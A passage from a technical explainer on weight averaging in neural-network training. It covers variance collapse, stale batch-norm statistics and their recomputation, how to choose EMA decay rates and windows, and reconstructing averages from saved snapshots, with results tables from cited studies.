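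Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, measured this effect in a more extreme setting. They trained two eight-layer linear networks on handwritten digits from different random starting weights, and averaged the two sets of weights. They split each layer's activations into a signal that depends on the image and an offset that doesn't. In the averaged network, the signal shrank towards zero from layer to layer while the offset grew, and in the last layers the offset was larger, so the output was nearly the same for every image. These networks had no batch norm. In a batch-norm network, each layer's learned shift acts as a bias, and the stored mean in the next layer would largely cancel it if the network were linear.

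Non-linearities prevent that cancellation. A rectified linear unit replaces negative values with zero, so its mean output depends on how widely its input varies. When the input has shrunk, the next layer subtracts the wrong mean, so the means are wrong in deep layers even though they are correct in the first. Shrinking can also leave a unit inactive for almost all images. If its input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a learned shift of −1, the unit is active for about 16% of images. If the signal shrinks to 0.33 of its original scale, that falls to about 0.1%.

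Skip connections reduce this loss of signal. They carry a block's input past its layers and add it to the block's output, so part of the signal avoids the faulty rescaling. If half of each block's output comes through the skip connection, a factor of 0.894 in the other half leaves about 0.947 of the total. After ten blocks, roughly 0.58 of the signal remains, compared with 0.33 in the plain chain. Qu and Horvath found that adding skip connections to linear networks generally improved the averaged network.

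### Variance collapse between separate networks

The same loss of variance is much easier to see when the averaged networks come from different runs. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) called it variance collapse in *REPAIR*. They trained pairs of networks independently and matched their hidden units, since two networks can learn similar units in different positions. Then they averaged each pair's weights and measured how much the activations varied across images.

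Their explanation starts from a first-layer unit, whose activation in the averaged network is the mean of its activations X₁ and X₂ in the original two. If these have equal variances,

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (0.5 + 0.5·corr(X₁, X₂)) · Var(X₁)

The correlation between matched units was typically about 0.4, so 70% of the variance remained after averaging. The formula agrees with the trace formula in the example with weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), where the two activations have a correlation of 0.6 and 80% of the variance remains, which equals the ratio of 1 to 1.25.

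Jordan and colleagues could not extend the calculation rigorously to deeper layers, but they expected the loss of variance to compound, and their measurements supported this. In a 35-layer fully connected network, the variance had fallen almost to zero by the last layer. In VGG and ResNet-50 networks, it fell more than tenfold. When they averaged two matched ResNet-18s, each with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the averaged network reached only 66.0%.

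The measurements also agree with the split between means and variances. In a batch-norm VGG-16 made by averaging two networks, Qu and Horvath compared the stored statistics with newly measured ones. The measured standard deviations were much lower than the stored ones, while the means were nearly the same.

With a long EMA window, a first-layer unit keeps a share of its variance roughly equal to the average correlation between its activations at different checkpoints. The next table shows how quickly the variance shrinks with depth if every layer in a plain chain keeps the same share.

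| Variance left per layer | Signal after 1 layer | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.949 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.894 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.837 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Checkpoints of one run are far more alike than independently trained networks because they share their starting weights and most of their training, and their units need no matching. A short window therefore belongs near the top of the table, where the loss is harmless. A longer window includes checkpoints that differ more, and in a deep network even a fairly small drop in correlation does damage. At 90% per layer, twenty layers leave about a third of the signal.

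### Evidence from a single training run

Morales-Brotons and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They evaluated each of their five weight EMAs with a moving average of the online network's batch-norm statistics, and again with statistics recomputed on the averaged model after every epoch. The EMAs with the longest windows failed with the moving-average statistics but recovered their full accuracy with the recomputed ones.

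This comparison changes only the batch-norm statistics, so it rules out the explanation that a long window fails because it mixes in poor early weights. Morales-Brotons and colleagues conclude that weights can be averaged over a longer window than batch-norm statistics can. They sometimes describe the failed models as diverging, but the weights themselves were fine.

The decay rates that worked best without recomputation support the same conclusion. The table gives the α with the best held-out accuracy in each of three runs.

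| Network and data | Batch norm | Initial learning rate | Best α without recomputation | Window in training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Yes | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.984, 0.984, 0.968 | 500 to 1,000 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.992, 0.984, 0.992 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.992, 0.984, 0.984 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | No | 0.05 | 0.998, 0.998, 0.998 | 8,000 |

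In all three runs, VGG-16, the only network without batch norm, did best with the longest window available, so its optimum may be even longer. None of the batch-norm networks did best with a window longer than 2,000 steps.

The learning rate also differs between the rows, and a lower rate reduces variation within the window with or without batch norm. ResNet-18 trained at 8 to 24 times the rate of VGG-16, so that comparison alone is weak. WideResNet-28-10 is a better match because it trained at only twice the rate of VGG-16, and its best window was still at most a quarter as long. VGG-16 also has no skip connections, which should make it more vulnerable to a shrinking signal, yet its best window was longer. The comparison is not controlled, but together with the recomputation test it makes stale statistics a much better explanation than the learning rate.

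### Networks without stored statistics

A network without batch norm has no running statistics to become outdated, but averaging its weights can still reduce the variance of its activations. Jordan and colleagues saw this variance collapse in plain fully connected networks too. The results for VGG-16 suggest that averaging weights within a single run reduces the variance too little to matter in that network.

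Batch-norm networks are probably more sensitive to weight averaging than plain networks because of how they train. In training mode, doubling all the weights that lead into a batch-norm channel also doubles the standard deviation that the layer divides by, so the output stays the same. The length of these weights therefore has no direct effect on the loss, and the network can train with large steps that would destabilize a plain network. At evaluation the layer divides by a fixed number, so the length does affect the output. Averaging noisy weights shortens them, and training has not made the network robust to that change.

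Layer normalisation (layer norm) avoids the problem by computing its statistics from the current input, in both training and evaluation. It takes the mean and variance across the features of a single example or, in a transformer, of a single word or image patch. The next layer norm therefore removes any uniform loss of scale from earlier layers. For example, the features 3, −1, 1 and 1 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so their normalised values are 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. If an earlier layer halves all four features, their mean and standard deviation halve too, and the normalised values don't change.

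Root-mean-square normalisation (RMS norm) leaves out the mean and divides each feature by the square root of the average squared feature, again for one example at a time. Both layer norm and RMS norm can have a learned scale, and layer norm usually has a learned shift, but the weight EMA averages these like any other parameters. Transformers usually have one of these two layers instead of batch norm, so most language models and vision transformers can use a long averaging window without new statistics. Kim and colleagues make this distinction in their experiments, where the language models have RMS norm and need no new statistics.

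Jordan and colleagues compared batch norm and layer norm in ResNet-20s with eight times the usual number of channels. They matched the units of two independently trained networks and averaged the weights. The averaged network had 32.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with batch norm and 90.3% with layer norm. They suggest that layer norm stops the loss of variance from compounding, though it can't undo the loss within a layer. But the ordinary ResNet-20 was more accurate with batch norm (93.6%) than with layer norm (92.4%).

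Batch norm also causes problems for optimisers that build averaging into training. Schedule-Free collects its statistics at the gradient point y, but the finished model is the average x. Kim and colleagues refresh the statistics before evaluating a Schedule-Free model, even though the two points are close together when κ is near 1. For a similar reason, the AlgoPerf benchmark now gives entrants more control over how batch-norm statistics update, according to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026). A version of Schedule-Free AdamW with the resulting fixes came first among 13 entries, and the older version without them came third. The ranking combines nine tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the statistics.

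## How batch-norm statistics are recomputed and what it gains

A training program can copy the averaged model's batch-norm statistics from the online network, average them along with the weights, or recompute them on the averaged model. Copying and averaging take almost no computation, but both leave the variances too large because the weights vary within the averaging window. Recomputing the statistics removes this error but requires running some data through the averaged model.

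### Copied and averaged statistics

In version 2.5 (2024), PyTorch's averaging class by default averages only the parameters and, at each update, copies the online network's current buffers into the averaged model. If the user sets use_buffers=True, the class applies the averaging rule to the buffers too. At α = 0.999, the running means and variances are then also averaged over a window of 1,000 updates.

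Averaging the checkpoints' batch-norm statistics gives better means than copying them from one checkpoint, but no better variances. In the earlier example, a first-layer unit has weights (1, 0.5) at one checkpoint and (1, −0.5) at another. If its two inputs have means of 0 and 2, the unit's mean activation is 1 at the first checkpoint, −1 at the second, and 0 with the averaged weights (1, 0). Averaging the statistics gives the correct mean of 0, while copying gives 1 or −1. Both methods store a variance of 1.25, but the correct variance for the averaged weights is 1.

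*Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (Cai, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2021) proposed using averaged batch-norm statistics in EMA teachers. These teachers had usually run in training mode, where the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. The student may use this dependence to lower its loss without learning useful features.

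Cai and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that statistics from the current batch do not fit weights averaged over many past steps. A teacher in training mode computes these statistics from its own activations, so they fit its weights except for sampling noise, whereas averaged variances are systematically too large.

They tested the idea with ResNet-50 on ImageNet in three existing methods. FixMatch trained on all the images, with labels for only 10% of them. For the self-supervised methods MoCo and BYOL, they measured how good the learned features were by training a linear classifier on 10% of the labels.

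| Method | Accuracy with batch statistics in the teacher | Accuracy of the original method | Accuracy with averaged statistics in the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 58.9% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| MoCo | 52.5% | 54.4% | 55.8% |
| BYOL | 52.0% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The original methods already worked around the leak. FixMatch had no separate teacher, MoCo shuffled images between processors, and BYOL pooled its statistics across processors. Averaged statistics did better than all three workarounds and need no communication between processors.

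The experiment did not include recomputation, which is impractical for a teacher that makes predictions at every training step. With batches of 128, measuring the statistics on just 1,000 images would add about eight forward passes to each step.

### Recomputation in PyTorch

PyTorch's function update_bn replaces the statistics without changing any weights:

1. It finds every batch-norm layer, resets the layer's stored mean to 0 and variance to 1, and sets its batch counter to zero.
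2. It switches the whole model to training mode, so that each layer normalises with the current batch's statistics and updates its stored values.
3. It sets each layer's "momentum" to None, which replaces the usual moving average with a cumulative one.
4. It runs every batch from a data loader through the model once, with gradient tracking off, and discards the outputs.
5. It restores the old momentum settings and the model's previous mode.

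After the nth batch, the cumulative average is

stored value ← stored value + (batch value − stored value)/n

If three batches give a channel means of 2.0, 1.7 and 2.3, the stored mean goes from 2.0 to 1.85 and back to 2.0. The first batch completely replaces the reset value, and all three batches end up with equal weight. With the usual factor of 0.1, the stored mean after three batches would be only 0.545, because the reset value of 0 would still have most of the weight.

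The program should call update_bn after the last update of the average. By default, another update would overwrite the new statistics with those of the online network. With use_buffers=True, it would mix the two. update_bn also skips, without warning, custom normalisation layers that do not inherit from PyTorch's batch-norm class.

Training mode also turns on dropout, which sets a random share of activations to zero and scales up the rest. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the surviving activations double, so an activation with mean 0 and variance 1 gets a variance of 2. A batch-norm layer directly after the dropout would store a variance of 2, but the variance at evaluation is 1 because dropout is off. Ordinary running statistics have the same flaw, and Wu and Johnson cite earlier work that recomputed variances to correct it. Switching only the batch-norm layers to training mode avoids the problem.

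The images used to recompute the statistics should resemble those the model will classify. Training loaders usually apply random augmentation, which can change the statistics. Flipping an image barely affects them, but some training recipes blend pairs of images, and an equal blend of two unrelated images has only half the pixel variance. A loader with the evaluation preprocessing gives statistics that fit better. If the model will classify a different kind of image from those it was trained on, the statistics can come from that kind instead, which Wu and Johnson describe as common practice when adapting a network to new data.

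### PreciseBN

Wu and Johnson call recomputed statistics PreciseBN, although Ioffe and Szegedy's original method worked the same way. The procedure runs many batches through a network with fixed weights and combines their means μ_B and variances σ_B², giving every sample equal weight:

mean = E[μ_B]

variance = E[μ_B² + σ_B²] − E[μ_B]²

E stands for the average over batches. The variance formula gives the average variance within batches plus the variance of the batch means. If two batches have means of 1 and 3 and a variance of 4 each, the average of μ_B² + σ_B² is (5 + 13)/2 = 9, and subtracting the square of the overall mean, 2², leaves 5. Averaging only the two variances would give 4, because it leaves out the difference between the batch means.

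PyTorch's update_bn averages only the variances, but it uses the unbiased estimate of each, which makes up for the missing term if all the values in a batch are independent. Values from different positions in one image are not independent, so the correction is somewhat too small in convolutional layers. With batches of a hundred or more shuffled images, the error is at most about 1%. Wu and Johnson tried several ways of combining the batches and found all of them worked about equally well.

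The order of the images matters more. If the loader delivers one class after another, the batch means differ widely and PyTorch's average misses much of the variance. The PreciseBN formula fixes this in the first batch-norm layer but not in deeper ones, because in training mode the first layer has already normalised each class separately and removed part of the difference between classes.

### How much data it takes

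Wu and Johnson measured the validation error of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ordinary running statistics and with statistics recomputed on samples of different sizes.

| Training batch size | Epoch | Running statistics | Recomputed on 1,000 images | Recomputed on 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100 of 100 | 23.7% | 23.57% | 23.54% |
| 8,192 | 30 of 100 | 52.8% | 39.44% | 39.42% |
| 8,192 | 100 of 100 | 24.0% | 23.77% | 23.73% |

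A thousand images were enough to recompute the statistics even at epoch 30, when the weights were still far from their final values. Using 10,000 lowered the error by at most 0.04 points, and choosing a different random sample of 1,000 changed it by about as much. Much smaller samples increased the error at the end of training, and the smallest raised the first model's error to 28.1%.

Wu and Johnson estimate that recomputing on 10,000 images after every epoch adds 0.5% to the compute needed to train on ImageNet. They assume a million training images per epoch and a backward pass that takes as much compute as a forward pass. A sample of the same size adds a larger share on a smaller dataset. On CIFAR's 50,000 images, with the same assumption about the backward pass, recomputing after every epoch adds 1% with a sample of 1,000 and 50% with a full pass. A single full pass at the end of a 200-epoch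 run adds only 0.25%.

Recomputation also works better with larger batches. Wu and Johnson trained a second ResNet-50 whose batch-norm layers normalized over only two images at a time. Its error was 35.5% with running statistics. Recomputing the statistics on 10,000 images lowered the error to 34.4% with batches of 2, 32.3% with batches of 10 and 32.0% with batches of 100 or more. In a small batch, one layer's noisy statistics change the activations used to compute the next layer's statistics, so errors accumulate with depth. Recomputation needs much less memory than training because it has no backward pass, so it can use larger batches.

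### The effect on accuracy

Morales-Brotons and colleagues report the test accuracy of their weight EMAs both with averaged batch-norm statistics, as Cai and colleagues use, and with recomputed ones. The models with recomputed statistics all use a decay rate of α = 0.998, while those with averaged statistics use whichever of the five decay rates did best in each run. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N are the versions in which about 40% of the labels are wrong.

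| Network and data | Averaged statistics | Recomputed statistics | Difference in points | α with averaged statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 78.54% | 0.55 | 0.992 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.88% | 82.73% | 0.85 | 0.984 to 0.992 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.39% | 95.62% | 0.23 | 0.992 to 0.996 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 67.56% | 67.97% | 0.41 | 0.992 |
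| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100N | 64.18% | 65.15% | 0.97 | 0.984 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10N | 86.40% | 86.71% | 0.31 | 0.984 to 0.996 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 (no batch norm) | 73.64% | 73.62% | −0.02 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

All six batch-norm networks improved. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the online weights reached 77.63%. Averaging over a short enough window gained 0.36 points, and averaging over a longer window and recomputing the statistics gained another 0.55. With wrong labels, averaging alone gained more than 8 points, and recomputation added comparatively little.

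The differences reflect both the new statistics and a longer window, which grew from 2,000 to 8,000 training steps for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. A further evaluation of that network roughly separates the two effects. When Morales-Brotons and colleagues recomputed the statistics after every epoch, the best test accuracy was 78.81% at α = 0.992 and 79.06% at α = 0.998. The longer window therefore added about 0.25 points, which leaves about 0.3 points for the statistics. They also found that recomputation always improved test accuracy when they compared models with the same α.

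VGG-16 has no batch-norm statistics to recompute, so it isolates the effect of the longer window, which was practically zero. But it is a weak control because its window at most doubled.

The comparison may understate the gain from recomputation. For several networks, the decay rates listed with averaged statistics differ from those that did best on held-out images. This suggests Morales-Brotons and colleagues picked these listed rates by test accuracy, which would favour the models without recomputation.

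They also used averaged statistics to choose the stopping epoch, which fell between 139 and 155 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. With statistics recomputed after every epoch, the model with α = 0.998 peaked at epoch 166, with accuracy half a point higher than in the table. Part of that gain comes from picking the best epoch on the test images. Poor statistics can affect which checkpoint a practitioner keeps as well as how well it performs.

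### Misleading validation losses

A case from August 2026 shows that poor batch-norm statistics can badly distort the choice of a checkpoint, even without weight averaging. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict how a simulated scene changes after an action. In three of the four training runs, the validation loss jumped up and down without improving, while the training loss stayed flat or fell. Singh at first concluded from the validation loss that the model was not learning.

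To find the cause, Singh scored fixed checkpoints in training and evaluation mode, on both held-out and training data. One checkpoint had a held-out loss of 4.60 in evaluation mode and 0.015 in training mode. Its losses on training data were almost the same as on held-out data, at 4.55 in evaluation mode and 0.015 in training mode, so the gap came from the mode and not from overfitting. Recomputing the batch-norm statistics on 100 to 200 batches lowered the held-out loss in evaluation mode to 0.0086. This is lower than the loss in training mode, probably because dropout is active in training mode.

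The gap appeared only when a batch-norm layer had a very small stored variance and the weights were still changing. One layer's stored variance was only 0.00019, so at evaluation it multiplied its input by about 72, and an error of 0.01 in the stored mean became 0.72 after normalisation. Such errors arose because the stored statistics lagged behind the changing weights. In a run whose learning rate accidentally fell and rose again, the gap vanished at the lowest rate and later grew to a factor of 186. The program saved the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss as the best one, but that checkpoint came from the epoch at which the gap vanished, so the program had selected for accurate statistics instead of a good model.

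A factor of 300 is extreme. In the original LeWorldModel checkpoint, the same layer had a variance about 89 times as large, and the loss was only 9% higher in evaluation mode than in training mode. But Singh's networks used their own running statistics. A weight EMA with a long window can have a larger mismatch between weights and statistics, so there is as much reason to doubt its validation curve.

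Small errors in the statistics can matter as well. Singh recomputed the statistics of a checkpoint that was already accurate. Its loss changed by less than 2%, but when the model planned routes to 50 goals, the outcome changed for seven.

### Averaging optimisers and image generators

AMUSE (Kim and colleagues, May 2026) needs new batch-norm statistics at every evaluation because, like Schedule-Free, it trains at the gradient point y but evaluates the average x. It temporarily computes x from y and the fast weights z, then restores y. The new statistics matter for the ResNet-50 and DenseNet classifiers in the study's image experiments.

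The mismatch should shrink as y moves towards x during training. With the settings from one of the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, y is 20% of the way from x to z during warm-up and 5% of the way after ten times as many steps.

In *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (February 2026), Yue, Jia and colleagues found that explicit recomputation was "not strictly necessary" for an image generator. Their encoder maps images to points on a high-dimensional sphere, and a decoder turns those points back into images. Some versions have a batch-norm layer at the encoder's output. The researchers compared measuring that layer's statistics on training images, measuring them on 500 generated images, and resetting them and letting them update during generation. For images made in four steps, the FIDs were 7.46, 7.30 and 6.85 respectively, so updating during generation did best. It did slightly worse than the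 other two on the inception score, another measure of image quality.

All three options discard the statistics from training, so this finding doesn't show that old statistics are safe to keep. Updating the statistics during generation is also a way of recomputing them on the data in use. The experiment did not test averaged weights either. Yue and colleagues found that a weight EMA made no noticeable difference to their generator, and suggest that its cosine learning-rate decay had already smoothed the weights.

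### When to recompute

Networks without batch norm don't need recomputation. For a finished averaged model with batch norm, the statistics should almost always be recomputed, because one pass through the training data takes little compute and long averaging windows depend on recomputed statistics. If validation scores are used to decide when to stop or which α to keep, the statistics should be recomputed before each evaluation. On a large dataset, using a sample of 1,000 to 10,000 images keeps the computation small.

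The main exception is an EMA teacher, because recomputing batch-norm statistics at every training step would take too long. For teachers, Morales-Brotons and colleagues recommend a lower decay rate so that averaged statistics remain usable. Recomputing the statistics also helps little once the learning rate has fallen almost to zero.

If it is unclear whether the stored batch-norm statistics are right for the averaged model, a practitioner can score the model twice on the same data in large, shuffled batches, once in evaluation mode and once with only the batch-norm layers in training mode. If the two results differ clearly, the stored statistics are wrong. A forward pass in training mode changes those statistics, so the test should run on a copy of the model.

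## How the decay rate is chosen

A decay rate α such as 0.999 is hard to judge by itself, because the stretch of training it covers depends on the batch size and on how often the program updates the average. Converting α into steps, epochs or images makes it easier to choose a stretch long enough to reduce noise but short enough to limit lag.

### From α to a length of training

After n further updates, a set of weights has α^n times the share it started with. The half-life is the number of updates that halves the share:

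half-life = ln 2 / (−ln α) ≈ 0.69/(1−α)

It is therefore about 69% as long as the averaging window of 1/(1−α) updates.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues tested windows of up to 8,000 steps, the longest using α = 0.998 with an update every 16 steps. An epoch of CIFAR takes 391 steps at 128 images per batch, so this window spans about 20 epochs, a tenth of the run. Updating at every step would require α = 0.998^(1/16) ≈ 0.999875 for the same window.

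| Measure of memory at α = 0.998 | Updates | Training steps | Epochs of CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 346 | 5,540 | 14 |
| Averaging window | 500 | 8,000 | 20 |
| Time until a share falls to 1% of its first value | 2,300 | 36,800 | 94 |

Papers differ in which of these measures they report, so the same α can appear to have a memory several times as long in one paper as in another. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), a study of choosing learning rates for large language models, uses a weight EMA instead of learning-rate decay in its short test runs. It gives the memory in tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads) and reports that the most recent 20 billion keep more than 1% influence on the average. If this means that a share falls to 1% of its initial value after 20 billion tokens, the averaging window is about 4.3 billion tokens.

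### New update intervals and batch sizes

Updating the average every T steps instead of every step requires replacing α with α^T to keep the averaging window the same length. On CIFAR, for example, keeping α = 0.998 but switching to an update at every step would shrink the window from 20 epochs to 1.3.

A change of batch size needs a similar correction. In *How to Scale Your EMA*, Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023) derived a rule that replaces the decay rate α with α^κ when the batch grows κ-fold (this κ is unrelated to the constant in Schedule-Free). A common recipe for SGD multiplies the learning rate by κ too. If the gradient hardly changes over κ small steps, one large step then lands about where they would. The small steps would have multiplied the old average's share by α^κ, so the large step should use α^κ as its decay rate.

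For κ = 8, a decay rate of 0.999 becomes 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.992. The window falls from 1,000 steps to about 125 but still covers the same number of images. The match is not exact, because with small steps the average also includes the intermediate positions. The difference is about (1−α)·κ(κ−1)/2 times the length of one small step, or 0.028 of a small step here.

Without assuming a constant gradient, Busbridge and colleagues also proved that the two averages stay close under SGD if the learning rate is small. For Adam, they derived the corresponding equations, which suggest the same rule, but did not prove that training follows them. On a noisy parabola, the best decay rate followed α^κ until the batch was 256 times its original size. At that point, the online weights had begun to depart from the original run, so the learning-rate recipe was failing too.

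For a ResNet-50 variant on ImageNet, α was tuned to 0.9999 at a batch size of 1,024, and the model was then trained with batches of 512 to 4,096 images. The averaged model kept roughly its original accuracy when the rule was used to adjust α for batch size, but lost a significant amount when α stayed at 0.9999. At a batch size of 4,096, that fixed α gives an averaging window of about 32 epochs, so poorly fitting batch-norm statistics may have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

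The rule matters less for the finished model when training lasts much longer than the averaging window. A speech recogniser trained with α = 0.99995 ended at a similar error rate with or without the rule, although the averaged models differed during training. The rule matters most for EMA teachers, whose decay rate also affects the online weights. When Busbridge and colleagues increased the batch size from 4,096 to 32,768 images for the self-supervised method BYOL, a classifier trained on the learned features lost 1.6% in accuracy with the rule and 44.56% without it.

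A half-life counted in training images makes both corrections automatic. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, write the decay rate as

α = 2^(−n/h)

where h is the half-life and n is the amount of training between updates, in the same unit. The CIFAR average above has a half-life of about 709,000 images. With updates every 16 steps of 128 images, n is 2,048 and the formula gives 0.998. With updates at every step and batches of 1,024, it gives 0.999.

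### How much the window matters

To measure sensitivity to α, Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with five averages and recomputed the batch-norm statistics after every epoch. The table shows each average's best test accuracy, as a mean over three runs. The online weights reached 77.63% at the end of training.

| α, updated every 16 steps | Same memory with an update at every step | Window in steps | Window in epochs | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best accuracy |
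|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.968 | 0.998 | 500 | 1.3 | 78.04% | 137 |
| 0.984 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.6 | 78.42% | 140 |
| 0.992 | 0.9995 | 2,000 | 5.1 | 78.81% | 152 |
| 0.996 | 0.99975 | 4,000 | 10 | 79.02% | 156 |
| 0.998 | 0.999875 | 8,000 | 20 | 79.06% | 166 |

Making the window 16 times longer added about one percentage point. The first two doublings each added almost 0.4 points, but the last added only 0.04, which is well within the variation between runs. The best window for this network is therefore probably not much longer than 8,000 steps, and any window of at least 4,000 steps should do almost as well.

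The longer averages also reached their best accuracy later. Lag explains about two thirds of the delay. The longest average peaked at epoch 166, when its weights were about 20 epochs old on average, so it was centred on epoch 146. The shortest average was centred on epoch 136 at its peak. Comparing all the averages at one early epoch will therefore underrate the long ones.

Without recomputing the batch-norm statistics, the best window for batch-norm networks was usually about 1,000 to 2,000 steps. The best window varied more with wrong labels. On held-out images, it was 500 to 1,000 steps for CIFAR-100N and 1,000 to 4,000 steps for CIFAR-10N.

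### The start of training

The contribution of the network's random initial weights decays slowly in an average with a long window. With α = 0.998 and an update every 16 steps, the initial weights would still make up 61% of the average after 10 epochs of CIFAR and 0.75% after 100.

The warm-up rule of Morales-Brotons and colleagues, which sets the decay rate to min(α, (t+1)/(t+10)), removes the initial weights from the average much faster. The rate is 1/10 at the first update, 2/11 at the second and 0.91 at t = 90. The initial weights' share of the average is the product of the rates so far, which falls to 1/55 after two updates and about 1/92,000 after ten.

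The limit reaches 0.998 at t = 4,490. If t counts training steps, that happens in epoch 12, which fits the paper's statement that the warm-up affects the first epochs. If t counted updates of the average, it would not happen until epoch 184, and the averaging window would keep growing for nearly the whole run. Anyone who copies the formula needs to know what t counts.

Early weights lose influence more slowly under the rule in *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (2025). The paper's neuroscience model estimates activity in brain areas that an experiment did not record, and it keeps an EMA of one module's weights to get steadier training targets. The decay rate after n steps is min(1 − 1/(n+1), 0.999). Until the rate reaches its limit of 0.999, after about 1,000 steps, the weights from all earlier steps have equal shares in the average. After ten steps, the weights from each step make up about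 a tenth of the average, but the influence of early weights is negligible by the end of a long run.

### Windows that grow with training

Karras and colleagues let the window grow throughout training. Their network did best with long averages, which would have given too much weight to the random start at a fixed α, and longer training runs favoured longer windows. In their average, the share of the weights from time τ is proportional to τ^γ, where a larger γ gives a shorter memory. The decay rate at step t is

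α(t) = (1 − 1/t)^(γ+1)

At t = 1 the decay rate is zero, so the initial weights drop out of the average. With γ = 6.94, the averaging window is 13 steps at step 100 and about 1,260 steps at step 10,000. If training lasts twice as long, the pattern of each step's share of the average stretches to twice the length.

Karras and colleagues describe the memory by its relative length, which is the standard deviation of the ages of the averaged weights divided by the training time so far. A γ of 6.94 gives a length of 10%. For an ordinary EMA that has run for many windows, this standard deviation is about one window, so a length of 10% is comparable to a window that covers a tenth of training. While its limit applies, the warm-up above behaves in nearly the same way, with γ = 8 and a length of about 9%.

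Meterez and colleagues chose their growing window by keeping five averages of each language model, with half-lives of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% of the steps taken so far. The 4% half-life always gave the lowest loss, so they used it for every model and every length of training. An average with this half-life has a relative length of about 5%.

### Several averages from one run

A single training run can test several decay rates by keeping a separate average for each, as in the studies with five parallel averages. For ResNet-50, five copies of the weights take about 450 MB. For larger models, the averages can be kept in CPU memory instead of GPU memory, as Ajroldi and colleagues did in some experiments. In most of their experiments, they saved checkpoints during training and tried different averaging windows afterwards, which takes disk space but doesn't require choosing α beforehand.

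Averaging saved checkpoints leaves out the training steps between them. Karras and colleagues included those steps by saving averages of the weights instead. Each saved average is a weighted sum of the online weights, so a combination of saved averages is also a weighted sum of the online weights, with different coefficients.

A program can compute the equal average of three successive sets of weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, without storing the three separately. If it saves A = (w₁ + w₂)/2 and then, after an update with α = 0.5, B = (A + w₃)/2, then A/3 + 2B/3 is exactly that average, and 2B − A recovers w₃.

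With thousands of steps between saved averages, an exact match is usually impossible. The method therefore finds the combination whose shares come closest to the desired ones, by least squares. If p_i(τ) is the share that saved average i gives to time τ and p(τ) is the desired share, the coefficients x solve

Σⱼ ⟨p_i, p_j⟩·x_j = ⟨p_i, p⟩ for every i

where ⟨p, q⟩ is the integral of p(τ)·q(τ) over training. The calculation involves only the shares, so it is cheap. The program uses the weights themselves only once, to form the final sum.

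Karras and colleagues kept two growing averages, with lengths of 5% and 10%, and saved both every 4,096 steps. From these they could reconstruct averages with lengths between 1.5% and 25% almost perfectly. The longest runs produced 512 saved averages, which take about 290 GB for a model with 280 million parameters at 16 bits per weight. Karras and colleagues estimate that some of their plots, which took one GPU-month to make, would have taken a thousand GPU-years with separate training runs.

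### What the reconstructions found

The best length depended on more than the network. Karras and colleagues trained six sizes of an image generator on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels and searched for the best length for each. They repeated the search with guidance, which pushes each image towards the requested class by exaggerating the difference between the model's prediction and the prediction of a second model that is not given the class. They also replaced FID with a similar distance based on features from DINOv2, a newer image network.

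| Parameters | Best length by FID | Best length by FID, with guidance | Best length by DINOv2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 13.5% | 4.5% | 20% |
| 280 million | 13% | 2.5% | 19% |
| 498 million | 10% | 3% | 15.5% |
| 777 million | 8.5% | 1.5% | 15.5% |
| 1,119 million | 8.5% | 2% | 15.5% |
| 1,523 million | 7% | 1.5% | 15% |

Guidance made the best averaging length three to six times shorter, and switching to the DINOv2 distance made it longer. A decay rate tuned for one way of using a generator can therefore be a poor choice for another. Karras and colleagues suspect this explains part of the large gap between results with and without guidance in some earlier papers.

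The best length also fell with model size, but the four larger models had lower learning rates than the 280-million-parameter model, and the three largest trained on fewer images. Since the best relative length rose slowly during training, the shorter runs may account for part of the trend. Karras and colleagues also report, as a preliminary finding, that the best average was shorter at a higher learning rate. The one-weight model predicts the same direction, because errors fade faster at a higher learning rate, so a shorter window is enough to cancel them.

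The best averaging window can differ between parts of a network. In an early version of the generator, changing the window length for a single block of weights lowered the FID from 7.24 to about 6.5. The effect disappeared in the final version, whose layers control the sizes of activations and weights. A single α for the whole network can therefore be a compromise, although the study did not try tuning every block.

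Later papers applied the method to other generators. *Exploring Magnitude Preservation and Rotation Modulation in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) found the best FID at a length of 15%. The training program had not saved an average of that length, and the reconstructed one improved FID by about 0.64 at every tested guidance strength. *LipDiffuser* (2025), which generates speech from silent video of a speaker's lips, used a saved average with a length of 10% and reconstructed averages of other lengths to test how length affected the speech.

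### Correcting the lag

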